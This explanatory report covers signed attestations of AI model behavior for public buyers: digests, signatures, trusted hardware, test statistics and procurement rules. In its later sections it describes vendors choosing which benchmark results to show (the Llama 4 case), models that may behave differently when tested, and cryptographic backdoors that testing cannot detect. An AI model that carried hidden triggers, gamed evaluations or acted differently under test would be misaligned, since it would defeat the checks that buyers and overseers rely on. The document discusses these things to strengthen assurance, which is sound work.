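# Signed attestations of AI model behavior for regulators and public buyers

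## What is a signed attestation of model behavior?

A signed attestation of model behavior is a digitally signed statement about what an AI model does, such as its failure rate on a named test. The signature ties the statement to one signer and, through a short fingerprint of the model's files, to one model. Altering the statement invalidates the signature, and a substituted model's files won't match the fingerprint. Software publishers have long signed the programs they release (code signing), and some governments have required a machine-readable list of a program's components (a software bill of materials). Whether regulators and public buyers could require something similar for a model's behavior is a newer and harder question, because a fingerprint can identify a model's files but not how the model behaves.

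Suppose a public health agency wants to buy a chatbot for its website, and some of the people who use it will be in distress. The vendor says the chatbot gives dangerous advice in fewer than 1% of risky conversations, which is a behavioral claim. The agency is the relying party, meaning it will act on the claim and be held responsible if the claim is wrong.

### What the agency can check today

A regulator or public buyer can start by reading the figures vendors publish about their models' behavior. For example, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* reports that a 2025 version of GPT-5 scored 92% for compliance with the company's desired behavior on more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, compared with 27% for the previous version. The grading was automated. OpenAI says in a companion document that AI models grade its safety tests, mainly against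 the company's own policy on disallowed content.

The model in the test may also differ from the one on sale. Anthropic runs its evaluations on suicide and self-harm without the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, to see the model's underlying tendencies. This makes sense for research, but it is awkward for a buyer, whose chatbot will have a system prompt. In its September 2026 tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the safety instructions in its consumer site's system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a catalogue of verification methods, rates self-reported evaluations as giving "very little confidence" on their own.

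The agency can also test the chatbot itself by writing a few thousand risky conversations, sending them to the chatbot and counting the bad answers. An early draft of an AI contract clause from the US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, let the government run automated assessments at any time with its own benchmarks, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*. Such tests provide real evidence without a signature, but they only show how the service behaved on the day of the test. A month later, the agency has only the model's name to judge whether the service is still the same.

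The name of a hosted model is weak assurance of how it will behave. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that the name refers to a service made up of weights (the numbers that training produces), system prompts, filters and server software, and that the provider can change any of these without changing the name. Between March 11 and May 10, 2026, they sent one fixed prompt, with fixed settings, to six OpenAI model names in batches of 100 requests. For each of the 69,600 responses, they recorded the identifier that OpenAI returns for the configuration behind the answer. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different identifiers, and the one with 37 was a dated snapshot, which developers treat as frozen. OpenAI does not document exactly what the identifier depends on, so much of this variation may come from harmless server changes,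 but an outsider cannot tell. Behavior does sometimes change under the same name. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, and OpenAI rolled it back within four days.

### What a signature would add

Brundage, Avin and colleagues gave an early statement of the general idea in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020). They defined verifiable claims as "falsifiable statements for which evidence and arguments can be brought to bear" on how likely they are to be true, and they wanted AI developers to make such claims because ethical principles alone gave outsiders little to check. They drew a comparison with air travel, where passengers rely on technology, norms, laws and institutions rather than the manufacturer's publicity. They proposed mechanisms including outside audits, red teaming (organized attempts to make a system misbehave), audit trails and secure hardware.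 They used "verification" loosely, to cover any evidence that makes a claim more or less likely to be true.

A signed attestation is a much narrower tool that records who claimed what about which model. In the chatbot case, a testing laboratory might sign a statement that the model with digest A, running with the system prompt with digest B, gave dangerous advice in 14 of the 2,000 conversations in the test set with digest C, according to the grading program with digest D. The agency can then link the 0.7% failure rate to a specific model, system prompt, test set and grading program.

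The digest lets the laboratory identify the model exactly without publishing it. It is a short string of fixed length that a hash function computes from a file of any size (64 hexadecimal characters for SHA-256, a common choice). Changing one weight in the vendor's model produces a quite different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same one. Large models are stored in many files, so CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends hashing each file separately, listing the digests in a manifest and signing the manifest. If the manifest leaves out the chatbot's system prompt and filters, the vendor can rewrite them and every digest will still match.

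To sign a message, the laboratory needs a pair of matched keys, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it publishes. It computes a signature from the private key and the message, s = Sign(private key, message). Anyone can then run Verify(public key, message, s), which succeeds only if the holder of the private key signed that exact message. If the vendor changes 14 failures to 4 before forwarding the report, the check fails.

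The agency still has to find out whose public key it has. A certificate is a signed statement that a given key belongs to a given party. An accreditation body might sign the laboratory's certificate, a national authority might sign the accreditation body's, and so on up to a key that the agency already trusts and has on file, called its trust anchor. The agency checks this certificate chain by verifying each signature in it.

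None of this stops a signer from issuing two contradictory reports or quietly replacing last year's. A transparency log, which is a public record that accepts only additions, exposes both. The operator regularly publishes a digest of the entire record, so anyone who kept an earlier digest can detect a later change or deletion. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies such a log to a public agency that uses AI to evaluate grant applications. The agency signs a manifest of the approved model, prompt and scoring rubric and enters it in the log, which prevents the agency from changing the rules retroactively. For the chatbot, the laboratory would log each test report.

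A chip can also sign an attestation. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated part of a computer, built so that the operating system and other software on the machine cannot read or alter what runs inside. The TEE can compute a digest of the code it has loaded and sign a report containing that digest, and the chip maker's certificates authenticate the signing key. If the vendor runs the chatbot inside a TEE, the agency can get the running model's digest from the hardware instead of relying on the vendor's statement.

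A zero-knowledge proof does a similar job mathematically. Along with the score, the vendor would hand over a proof that the model with digest A produces that score, and the agency could check the proof without learning anything more about the weights. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, building on earlier work, treats a TEE's report as a hardware-backed zero-knowledge proof, since both can convince someone of a fact about a file that stays secret. Using a zero-knowledge proof instead of a TEE means the agency has to trust the proof system rather than the chip maker's engineering. It also requires computation that Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, judged too heavy to extend efficiently to neural networks.

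### Who does what

Engineers have a settled vocabulary for the hardware version of attestation. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes the roles in remote attestation, in which one computer gives another believable information about its own state. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, published the document in January 2023. Known as RATS (for "remote attestation procedures"), it has informational status, which means it is an agreed architecture but not a formal standard.

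| Role | What it does | Who fills it for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed evidence about its own state | The vendor's server, with the model loaded in a TEE |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware that signs the evidence | The chip maker |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the digests that the evidence should match | The vendor, or the laboratory that tested the model |
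| Verifier | Checks the evidence against endorsements and reference values | An audit body, or the agency's own technical staff |
| Relying party | Decides what to do with the result | The agency |

The result can reach an agency in two ways. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the vendor's server gets a result from the verifier and shows it to any buyer who asks. In the background-check model, the server sends its raw evidence to the agency, which passes it to a verifier. The passport model is convenient for a vendor with many public customers, because one appraisal can serve them all.

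The reference values need a buyer's closest scrutiny. The verifier can compute the right digest itself only if the weights are public. If they are secret, as Imamura observes, it learns only that something with the given digest is running. A digest identifies a program but doesn't guarantee anything about what the program does. If the vendor both supplies the reference value and runs the server, a match shows only that the vendor has been consistent. A match with the digest in the laboratory's report is much more useful, because it shows that the model in service is the one the laboratory tested.

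The comparison also matters because a valid signature can cover evidence about the wrong model. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) reports a small experiment that simulated a model swap by recording a different digest in the place reserved for the model. The signature still verified, but the recorded values no longer matched the reference values, and the outcome was "contested". An agency that checked only the signature would have accepted the swap. The experiment used a software emulation of the security chip and a stand-in digest instead of one from a real model, so it tests the protocol but provides little evidence about hardware.

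The laboratory's own report fits this scheme loosely, since it doesn't involve a machine producing evidence about itself. CoSAI calls this simpler arrangement the claimant model. Every claim has the form "as attested by identity A", and the buyer decides whether to trust A, then checks the signature. If A turns out to have signed something false, the signature makes it hard for A to deny having made the claim, and the buyer can stop trusting A.

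### Four kinds of claim

An attestation can carry quite different claims, and vendors and buyers can easily talk past each other about which one is on offer.

The simplest claim is about identity, for example that these files are version 3 of the chatbot's model, with digest A. The next is about provenance, or how the model was made. In Duddu and colleagues' method, a TEE trains a model and then signs the digests of the training data, the model's architecture and the finished model together. This could show the agency that the model was trained on a particular safety dataset, but not whether the training worked.

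A test claim gives a model's score on a set of test data. Duddu and colleagues write it as Sign(h(M), h(D), a), where h is the hash function, M the model, D the test data and a the accuracy, meaning the share of test items the model labels correctly. Their models were small classifiers, the largest with under 15 million parameters, and each test item had a correct label. A conversation with a person in distress has no such label, so a person or program has to judge the model's answer. The laboratory's statement above therefore needs a digest of the grading program, because a more lenient grader can lower the measured failure rate from 3% to under 1% for the same model on the same conversations.

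An output claim is that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular input. Duddu and colleagues write it as Sign(h(M), h(I), h(O)), where I is the input and O is the output. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) adds the system prompt to the signed material and hashes the weights only once, at startup, so later answers can refer to the same digest. Because the evidence contains digests, a user's message can stay private. Such records would matter most after an accident. Authorities in Europe and the United States acted after reports emerged in late December 2025 that xAI's Grok could generate sexualized images of minors, but Ristea and Mavroudis note that it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version replaced it.

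The agency needs at least two of these together. A test claim describes a model that may never serve one of the agency's users. An output claim shows which model produced an answer, but without a test claim the agency doesn't know how well that model performs. Both claims contain the digest h(M), which shows that the model that answered this person is the one that failed 14 times in 2,000. In June 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that hardware to match the model under evaluation to the model in deployment was one to four years away.

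### Signed forms

Procurement officers already use the word "attestation", but usually for an ordinary written statement rather than the kind of attestation this report describes. For example, GSA's final AI clause, which took effect on October 19, 2026, covers purchases of chatbots that handle government data. Contractors have to demonstrate compliance by means that include "subcontractor attestations", according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. A supplier's statement about its own product, often signed by a company officer, is a self-attestation.

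A form of this kind can make a company legally responsible for a statement, which cryptography cannot do. But it typically refers to the product by name, so the agency cannot use it to tell whether next month's chatbot is the one the officer had in mind. A cryptographic signature ties the statement to an exact set of files, but it verifies even if the statement is false. CoSAI says that signing does not by itself guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. To get both legal responsibility and a link to exact files, a buyer can ask for an officer's statement that cites the digest of the tested configuration and is signed with the company's key.

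## What does a valid attestation prove about how a model behaves?

A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed a particular statement, but by itself it proves nothing about the model's behavior. The conclusions a buyer can draw about the chatbot depend on which facts the signer included and on several assumptions about how those facts were produced.

### The fields

If the laboratory's report on the health agency's chatbot gave only the model's name, a failure rate and a signature, the vendor could deliver a quite different product without changing the report. Each field in a fuller report rules out one way of doing that. Some fields cover the setup around the model: the tools it can use, such as web search; the filters, which are separate programs that block some messages; and the sampling settings, which control how much chance affects the choice of each word.

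| Field | What the vendor could do unnoticed without it |
|---|---|
| Digest of the weights | Sell a cheaper or differently trained model under the tested name |
| Digest of the system prompt | Test with careful safety instructions, then delete them |
| Digest of the tool list | Add a web search that feeds the model text nobody tested |
| Digest of the filters | Switch off the filter that caught the worst answers |
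| Sampling settings | Test with the most predictable settings and serve with looser ones |
| Digest of the test code, including the grader | Substitute a more lenient grader |
| Digest of the test data | Drop the hardest conversations |
| Result, with counts and uncertainty | Report "0% failures" from a test of 20 prompts |
| Date | Present an old result from before the questions leaked |
| Signer | Pass off an in-house test as an independent laboratory's |

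These details can change a score considerably. Anthropic, for example, found that a system prompt improved Claude Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) describe a prototype in which a TEE runs a test and signs a record tying digests of the model, the test code and the test data to a single result. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. On a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, a copy at higher numerical precision scored 58.9%, while a copy with its weights compressed to 4 bits each to save memory scored 51.4% inside the TEE. The two copies also ran with different context sizes, so compression may not explain the whole gap. A buyer who knew only that the model was Llama-3.1-8B couldn't tell which copy produced the score.

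Even a long list of digests can leave something out. The prototype's record has no separate fields for a system prompt or filters, so a chatbot vendor would have to put them inside the test code or add fields. Imamura points out that a program may load shared libraries only when it starts, and those libraries can change without changing the program's digest. The software that serves the model therefore needs a digest too.

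The date matters because a test report can be reused. In Imamura's scheme, the developer obtains the signed audit result once, before deployment, and shows it again for every later installation. Nothing in the result proves that it is recent.

### From a valid signature to a safe model

Getting from "the signature checks" to "the chatbot is safe to use" takes seven inferences, and every one of them rests on an assumption.

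1. *The holder of the private key signed this exact report.* This assumes that nobody can forge a signature or construct a second file with the same digest. It is the safest assumption on the list.
2. *The laboratory signed it.* This assumes that the key really belongs to the laboratory and that nobody has stolen it.
3. *The laboratory ran the test and counted 14 failures in 2,000 conversations.* This assumes an honest laboratory and working test code or, where a TEE signed the result, sound hardware.
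4. *The chatbot now answering the public is the one in the report.* This assumes that the agency can get trustworthy digests of everything in service, including the prompt and the filters.
5. *The chatbot fails in about 0.7% of conversations like the ones in the test.* This assumes a large enough test, a fair draw of conversations and no worse results that the vendor has kept back.
6. *It fails about as rarely with real users.* This assumes that real conversations resemble the test, that the model did not learn the test in training, and that it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.
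7. *It is safe to use.* This assumes that the test measured the harms that matter and that 0.7% is low enough. No laboratory can settle that for the agency.

Certificates, digests and secure hardware mainly support the first four inferences. They also make cheating on the rest easier to trace, but they can't compensate for a test that is too small or irrelevant.

### How much a clean result shows

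Imagine that the laboratory sends the chatbot 500 risky prompts and finds no failures at all. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of 500 good answers in a row is (1 − p)^500. The usual convention is to find the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^500 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.006

If a model passes all 500 prompts in a test, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.6%, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of prompts. A perfect score on 500 prompts is therefore compatible with about 6,000 failures in a million similar conversations. To lower the bound to one failure in a million, the laboratory would need about three million prompts without a failure.

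By the same arithmetic, the laboratory's test supports the vendor's original claim of a failure rate below 1% but doesn't establish it at the usual standard. The laboratory found 14 failures in 2,000, or 0.7%, but the 95% upper bound is about 1.1%. Establishing the claim would have required 12 failures or fewer. The reason for putting the counts in the result field is that readers of a signed report couldn't calculate this bound from "0.7%" alone.

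Small tests are also noisy. Schnabl and colleagues measured how often their compressed model produced toxic answers in three computing setups and got 2.4%, 2.0% and 1.7%. They attribute the differences to random sampling. With 500 prompts and a true rate of 2%, chance typically moves the result by about 0.6 percentage points in either direction. If a contract set the limit at 2%, the same model could pass one test and fail the next.

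These figures are valid only if the prompts are independent draws from one population. Test writers often produce a long list by rewording a short one. If the 500 prompts were ten versions each of 50 situations, and the chatbot always treated the ten versions alike, the laboratory would have only 50 independent observations, and the upper bound would be 5.8% instead of 0.6%. A digest of the test data makes later changes to the list of prompts detectable, but somebody still has to read the list to notice the repetition.

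### The tests nobody sees

A vendor who can choose which test results to show is much more likely to have a clean report to present. Suppose a model fails 1% of the time and a test uses 200 prompts. The chance that the model gets through with no failures is 0.99^200, or about 13%. If the vendor commissions ten independent tests of the same kind, the chance that at least one is clean is 1 − (1 − 0.134)^10, or about 76%. The vendor can then hand over a clean report and withhold the others. The signature on that report still verifies, every digest matches, and the laboratory did see 200 good answers.

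An agency that knew about the ten attempts could correct for them. A single clean test needs 299 prompts to support a claim of "below 1%" at the 95% level. If the vendor had ten attempts, the clean one would need about 525 prompts to give the same protection. But the agency can't make this correction from a single attestation, because it doesn't include the number of attempts. A vendor that made about 135 attempts at a 525-prompt test would again have an even chance of at least one clean report.

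Imamura, whose system runs automated audits on secret code or weights inside a TEE, acknowledges that a developer may run many audits and present only the favorable ones. A verdict therefore shows that a particular audit, under a particular configuration, produced the reported results, but other audits may have failed. He advises relying parties to prescribe the audit configurations they want instead of accepting whatever the developer presents.

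Prescribing the test in a contract stops a vendor from picking an easy one. But if the test draws fresh questions or the model's answers vary by chance, the vendor can still take the test repeatedly and report only the best result, so the contract would also have to require disclosure of every attempt.

AI developers already have opportunities for this kind of selection. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examines Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a public leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The paper found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there in a single month before releasing its Llama 4 models. The leaderboard did not require developers to publish the score of every variant they submitted.

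Estimates of how much this inflates a score differ. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that a plotted gain of more than 100 points came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread, and estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. On the usual scale, 11 extra points raise a model's chance of beating an equal rival from 50% to about 52%, while 100 points raise it to 64%. Both sides have a stake in the answer, since most of the researchers behind the critique worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product.

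LMArena also makes two arguments that a buyer should take seriously. The first is that trying many variants helps a developer find a better model, so some of the gain in score is real. The second is that any gain from luck fades as visitors keep voting after the release. This second argument works for a live leaderboard but not for a signed report, because the reported score doesn't change after the vendor selects it, and any gain from luck remains.

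### The Llama 4 score

Meta gave the clearest public example of a score that belonged to another model. On April 5, 2025, it released two models for anyone to download. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised a second-place leaderboard score of 1417 for one of them, Maverick, but attributed the score to "an experimental chat version", which was not the one people could download. Meta's own materials described the experimental version as "optimized for conversationality", according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025).

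Within days, the leaderboard's operators released more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head results, said that Meta should have made the customization clearer, and added the downloadable Maverick to the leaderboard (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reported that the experimental version gave long, heavily formatted answers in the published comparisons. The downloadable version ranked 32nd. Willison, an independent AI researcher, told The Verge that he couldn't use the model that had earned the high score.

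If the signed score had included a digest of the experimental model's files, anyone could have hashed Maverick's public weights and found that the two digests didn't match. Meta had disclosed that the models differed, but many readers missed it. A short program can compare the digests, so catching the mismatch wouldn't have depended on readers noticing the disclosure.

A mismatch would not have shown how much the two versions differed, since changing one weight alters a digest as thoroughly as retraining the whole model does. Buyers would need a way to recognize harmless changes, or they would soon start ignoring mismatches. Schnabl and colleagues address one common case by having a TEE compress the model and sign both digests, which proves that the compressed version came from the original. It doesn't prove that the two behave alike, and the scores above suggest that they may not.

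The problem may also have gone beyond one leaderboard. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. A buyer could catch this too by comparing digests across the whole table of results, since excellent scores that each belong to a different digest are very weak evidence about any one product.

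Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires developers who want a model listed on the leaderboard before its public release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they intend to release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. This is a self-attestation, so it works only if somebody notices the difference. Developers may still test several variants in private, but a pre-release score stays "preliminary" until enough new votes come in.

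### A true score on the wrong test

Even if the vendor discloses every test and every digest matches, the score can mislead if the model was trained on the test questions. A chatbot trained on the 2,000 test conversations may have memorized good answers to them without learning to respond well to others. Meta faced a rumor of this kind over Llama 4, and Ahmad Al-Dahle, its head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test sets. A digest of the test data could not have settled the matter, because it identifies the questions but doesn't show who had seen them or when.

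Training on similar questions can also raise a model's score. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of leaderboard data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% lifted its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena answers that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result is weak evidence about a live leaderboard with human voters. That may be right, but it makes the finding more worrying for attestations, because a testing laboratory is likely to use a fixed set of questions and an automated judge.

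The public may also use the chatbot in ways that the test didn't cover. *Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026), which favors machine-readable labels for AI risks, compares AI with information security, where companies have long certified themselves against a standard called ISO 27001. That standard covers how an organization manages security, whereas a statement about a model covers what the product does, and the same model may respond differently to kinds of prompts that nobody tried at certification. If the laboratory tested single messages from adults in English, its 0.7% is weak evidence of how the chatbot will respond to a teenager who writes forty messages in Spanish. The statistical bound applies only to conversations drawn from the same population as the test.

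A model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in actual use, so even a large, realistic test can produce the wrong result.

### Hidden triggers and claims of absence

The failures discussed so far have been accidents. A dishonest vendor could also build a model with a backdoor, so that it behaves perfectly in every test but misbehaves when it receives a secret signal. Buyers would like a signed statement that a model has no backdoor.

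Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that testing cannot always support such a statement. Their example is a bank that hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank checks the model on sample applications and finds it accurate. But the firm can tell any paying customer how to change a few insignificant digits in an application so that the model approves it.

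One of their constructions uses a digital signature, as an attestation does. The firm treats each input as a message m followed by some spare digits z, and adds a small component to the model that runs Verify(public key, m, z). On ordinary inputs the check fails and the original model answers as usual. To trigger the backdoor, the firm replaces z with a real signature on m, which only the holder of the private key can compute. The check then succeeds and the component controls the output. Without the private key, nobody with realistic computing power can find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. Clean results on five hundred prompts, or even five hundred million, would therefore be no evidence against this backdoor.

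The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but secure digital signatures are impossible without them, so an agency that relies on a signed attestation has already accepted the assumption.

This construction hides the backdoor from testers, who can only send inputs and read outputs. Someone examining the model's internals might well spot the extra component. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore gave a second construction that withstands inspection of the weights and the training data. The firm runs the agreed training method faithfully on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Telling the resulting model from a clean one would require solving problems about high-dimensional lattices that cryptographers believe are intractable.

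This stronger result has a narrower scope. It covers simple classifiers with a single hidden layer, trained by a method that picks the layer's features at random and leaves them fixed. Engineers normally go on to adjust all of a network's weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor of this type would survive that. The result therefore doesn't prove that anyone can hide such a backdoor in a modern chatbot from an inspector with full access. It does show that, even for these simple networks, a signed record of the training data and code would not rule out a backdoor unless somebody also vouched for the random numbers used in training.

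*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) identifies another limit on the threat. It considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. Such an attacker has to teach the model a rule for which inputs count as triggers. If the model can learn this rule from labeled examples, a defender with as many examples can run the same training and learn it too. The attacker therefore can't install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker and the defender succeeded together when the trigger depended on a single secret position in the input, but both did no better than chance when it depended on a fully random key.

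This gives the agency only limited assurance. The defender in Kaneko's proof has full access to the model and already knows some triggers, perhaps from an earlier incident. More importantly, the proof covers only backdoors that enter the model through the labels, regardless of who runs the training. A dishonest vendor could instead write the backdoor into the weights or choose the random numbers itself.

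Claims that a model can behave in some way therefore need different treatment from claims that it can't. One recorded conversation in which the chatbot gives dangerous advice proves that it can do so, but no number of harmless conversations proves that it can't. Imamura similarly distinguishes a formal proof, which can establish a property under its stated assumptions, from a search for bugs, which shows only that the search found no failure. A laboratory can honestly sign "we looked for backdoors with these methods, for this long, and found none." It would be unwise for a laboratory to sign, or for an agency to request, the statement "this model has no backdoor."

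## What did requiring bills of materials and code signing achieve?

Software bills of materials help public buyers find out which of their products contain a newly discovered flaw, and code signing lets them confirm that a program came from its publisher unaltered. Neither describes how a program behaves. The US government also required its software suppliers to attest to how carefully they worked. The White House dropped that requirement less than two years after agencies got a standard form for it. Supporters and opponents of the repeal cited no figures on whether the form had made software safer.

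### A sample entry

The health agency's chatbot needs ordinary software around the model, for example to receive messages and keep logs, and the vendor will have taken much of it from other people. An SBOM lists these components. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, published in July 2026 by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner organizations, lists 17 fields that every SBOM should contain, up from seven in 2021. Nine describe the document itself, such as its author, the author's digital signature and the tool that generated it. The other eight describe each component. For Log4j, a free library that many programs use to keep logs, those eight might read as follows.

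| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component name | log4j-core |
| Component version | 2.14.1 |
| Component producer | Apache Software Foundation |
| Component identifier | `pkg:maven/org.apache.logging.log4j/log4j-core@2.14.1` |
| Hash value | 64 hexadecimal characters |
| Hash algorithm | SHA-256 |
| License | Apache-2.0 |
| Dependency relationship | The chatbot's message server includes this component |

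The identifier lets users look up the component in databases of known flaws. In December 2021, security researchers disclosed a flaw in Log4j, present in version 2.14.1, that let anyone who could get the library to record a certain short text run their own code on the server. An agency with an SBOM for each of its products could search them for Log4j and quickly learn which products to check, instead of having to ask every vendor.

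At best, then, an SBOM shows which components a program contains. The agency could have a complete and accurate SBOM for the chatbot's software and still learn nothing from it about how the chatbot answers a person in distress.

### From build to installation

Code signing happens after the publisher's build system turns the source code into a finished program. The publisher signs the program's digest and attaches the signature and a certificate from a company called a certificate authority. A separate service often adds a signed date so that the signature can still be checked after the certificate expires.

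When a customer installs the program, their computer follows the certificate chain to a trust anchor that came with the operating system. It then recomputes the digest and checks the signature. If a check fails, the computer warns the customer or refuses to install the program.

A signature protects a program only from changes made after the publisher signs it. In 2020, investigators discovered that attackers had broken into SolarWinds, whose network-management software many federal agencies used. The attackers had inserted their own code into an update while SolarWinds was building it, and the company then signed the result. Customers' computers accepted the signature as valid and installed the update. The attackers didn't need to steal a signing key, which is another way to get malicious code signed.

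### The attestation form

President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 in May 2021 in response to the SolarWinds attack. A valid signature had not protected the victims, and much of the order dealt with what happens before a company signs its software. It told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidance on secure software development, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, to make those agencies follow it.

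In September 2022, OMB director Shalanda Young issued memorandum M-22-18, *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (Young, 2022), which told agencies to use only software whose producers could attest to following the NIST practices. Self-attestation by the supplier was the minimum, and a report from an approved outside assessor could replace it. Each agency could decide whether to ask for a software bill of materials (SBOM), so the federal government never had a general SBOM requirement, although one trade publication headlined the memorandum's eventual repeal *SBOM Regs Rolled Back*.

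The attestation requirement took effect slowly. M-22-18 gave agencies 270 days, until June 11, 2023, to collect attestations for critical software. Two days before that deadline, *Update to Memorandum M-22-18* (Young, 2023) moved it to three months after OMB's approval of a standard form, which CISA released in March 2024. The Department of Commerce (2024) applied the requirement to new IT purchases from June 8, 2024, more than three years after the executive order.

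Young's update, M-23-16, also narrowed the requirement. Agencies no longer needed attestations from the makers of components inside a product, or for free software such as web browsers. She exempted free software because its users can't negotiate with its producer. A requirement for AI models would run into the same problem whenever an agency downloads an open model at no cost, because the agency has no paid supplier it could require to sign.

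A supplier's chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, had to sign the form. CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024) has the signer state that, "to the best of my knowledge", the company consistently uses listed practices. These include separating the environments where it builds software, requiring multi-factor authentication, keeping records of where code came from and scanning for vulnerabilities before each release. The signer also promises to notify agencies if the company stops. The signer makes no statement about the finished program, so a careful company could sign truthfully and still sell software with a serious flaw.

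A supplier that couldn't attest to every practice could instead list the practices it was missing, explain how it was reducing the risk and submit a plan for adopting those practices. The agency could then keep using the software if it found the documents satisfactory and asked OMB for an extension.

In January 2025, Biden ordered CISA to develop a central process for verifying that the forms were complete. Trump removed that instruction in June, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach*. On January 23, 2026, OMB's new director, Russell Vought, rescinded both of Young's memoranda. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), he described them as "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes that prioritized compliance over genuine security investments".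 He added that they had kept agencies from tailoring their own requirements and had neglected insecure hardware.

### The argument over the repeal

In CyberScoop's *OMB rescinds 'burdensome' Biden-era secure software memo*, Nick Leiserson, a cybersecurity official under Biden, argued that the uniform form used the government's purchasing power to improve software for everyone, and that the repeal left nothing in its place. He also disputed that the form was burdensome, citing the government's estimate of three hours and 20 minutes per form. If each agency now writes its own form, suppliers will have more paperwork. *Software De-Simplified* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the form as one of the few cybersecurity requirements that applied to contractors across all federal agencies.

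Leiserson's point about duplication is strong. His figure for the burden is less persuasive because it covers gathering information and completing the form but not the cost of adopting the practices. Vought's complaint also has a weakness. Tim Mackey of the security company Black Duck noted that the memorandum calls the old process unproven and then refers agencies to the same NIST practices that the form was based on.

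Other security vendors welcomed the change. Kevin Greene of BeyondTrust said that self-attestation turns into a box-checking exercise, and David Brumley of Bugcrowd recommended penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break into a system. Bugcrowd sells security testing, so Brumley has a commercial interest in recommending it, but it is reasonable to prefer testing a product over certifying the process behind it. That is a reason to favor behavioral claims, which are at least based on what happened when somebody tried the product.

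The government also had no good way to tell whether the form worked. M-23-16 required OMB to count the products that fell short of the minimum requirements, which would have measured compliance. To find out whether attested products had fewer serious flaws, the government would have had to compare them with products whose makers had not signed. A government that required behavioral attestations without planning such a comparison could end up in the same argument a few years later.

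### What agencies may still ask for

Vought's memorandum lets agencies keep using the old form. They may also write contracts that require a current SBOM on request. For a cloud service, the memorandum says the contract should ask for an SBOM of the "runtime production environment", the live system that serves customers. A hosted chatbot is a cloud service, so the health agency would want this kind of SBOM. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their own software and hardware.

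Mitch Herckis, a former White House technology official now at the security company Wiz, said in Nextgov's *OMB reverses Biden-era software attestation order* (2026) that providing software bills of materials on demand makes sense because software is always changing. Suppliers may find the new arrangement less convenient, since the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reports that some agencies had already modified the common form and expects more variants. The firm also doubts that a proposal to add attestation to the government's general purchasing rules, open since 2023, will move forward.

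### The European duty

The European Union is stricter about SBOMs. As CISA notes, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. This is a condition of selling in the EU, so it also covers products that no government buys. The SBOM must list at least the top-level components, whereas CISA now also wants the components inside those, with no limit on depth. Manufacturers don't have to publish the SBOM, but market authorities can ask to see it.

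It is too early to know what the European requirement will achieve. Under the text adopted in 2024, manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities from September 11, 2026, and most other duties, including the SBOM, apply from December 11, 2027.

### How good are the lists?

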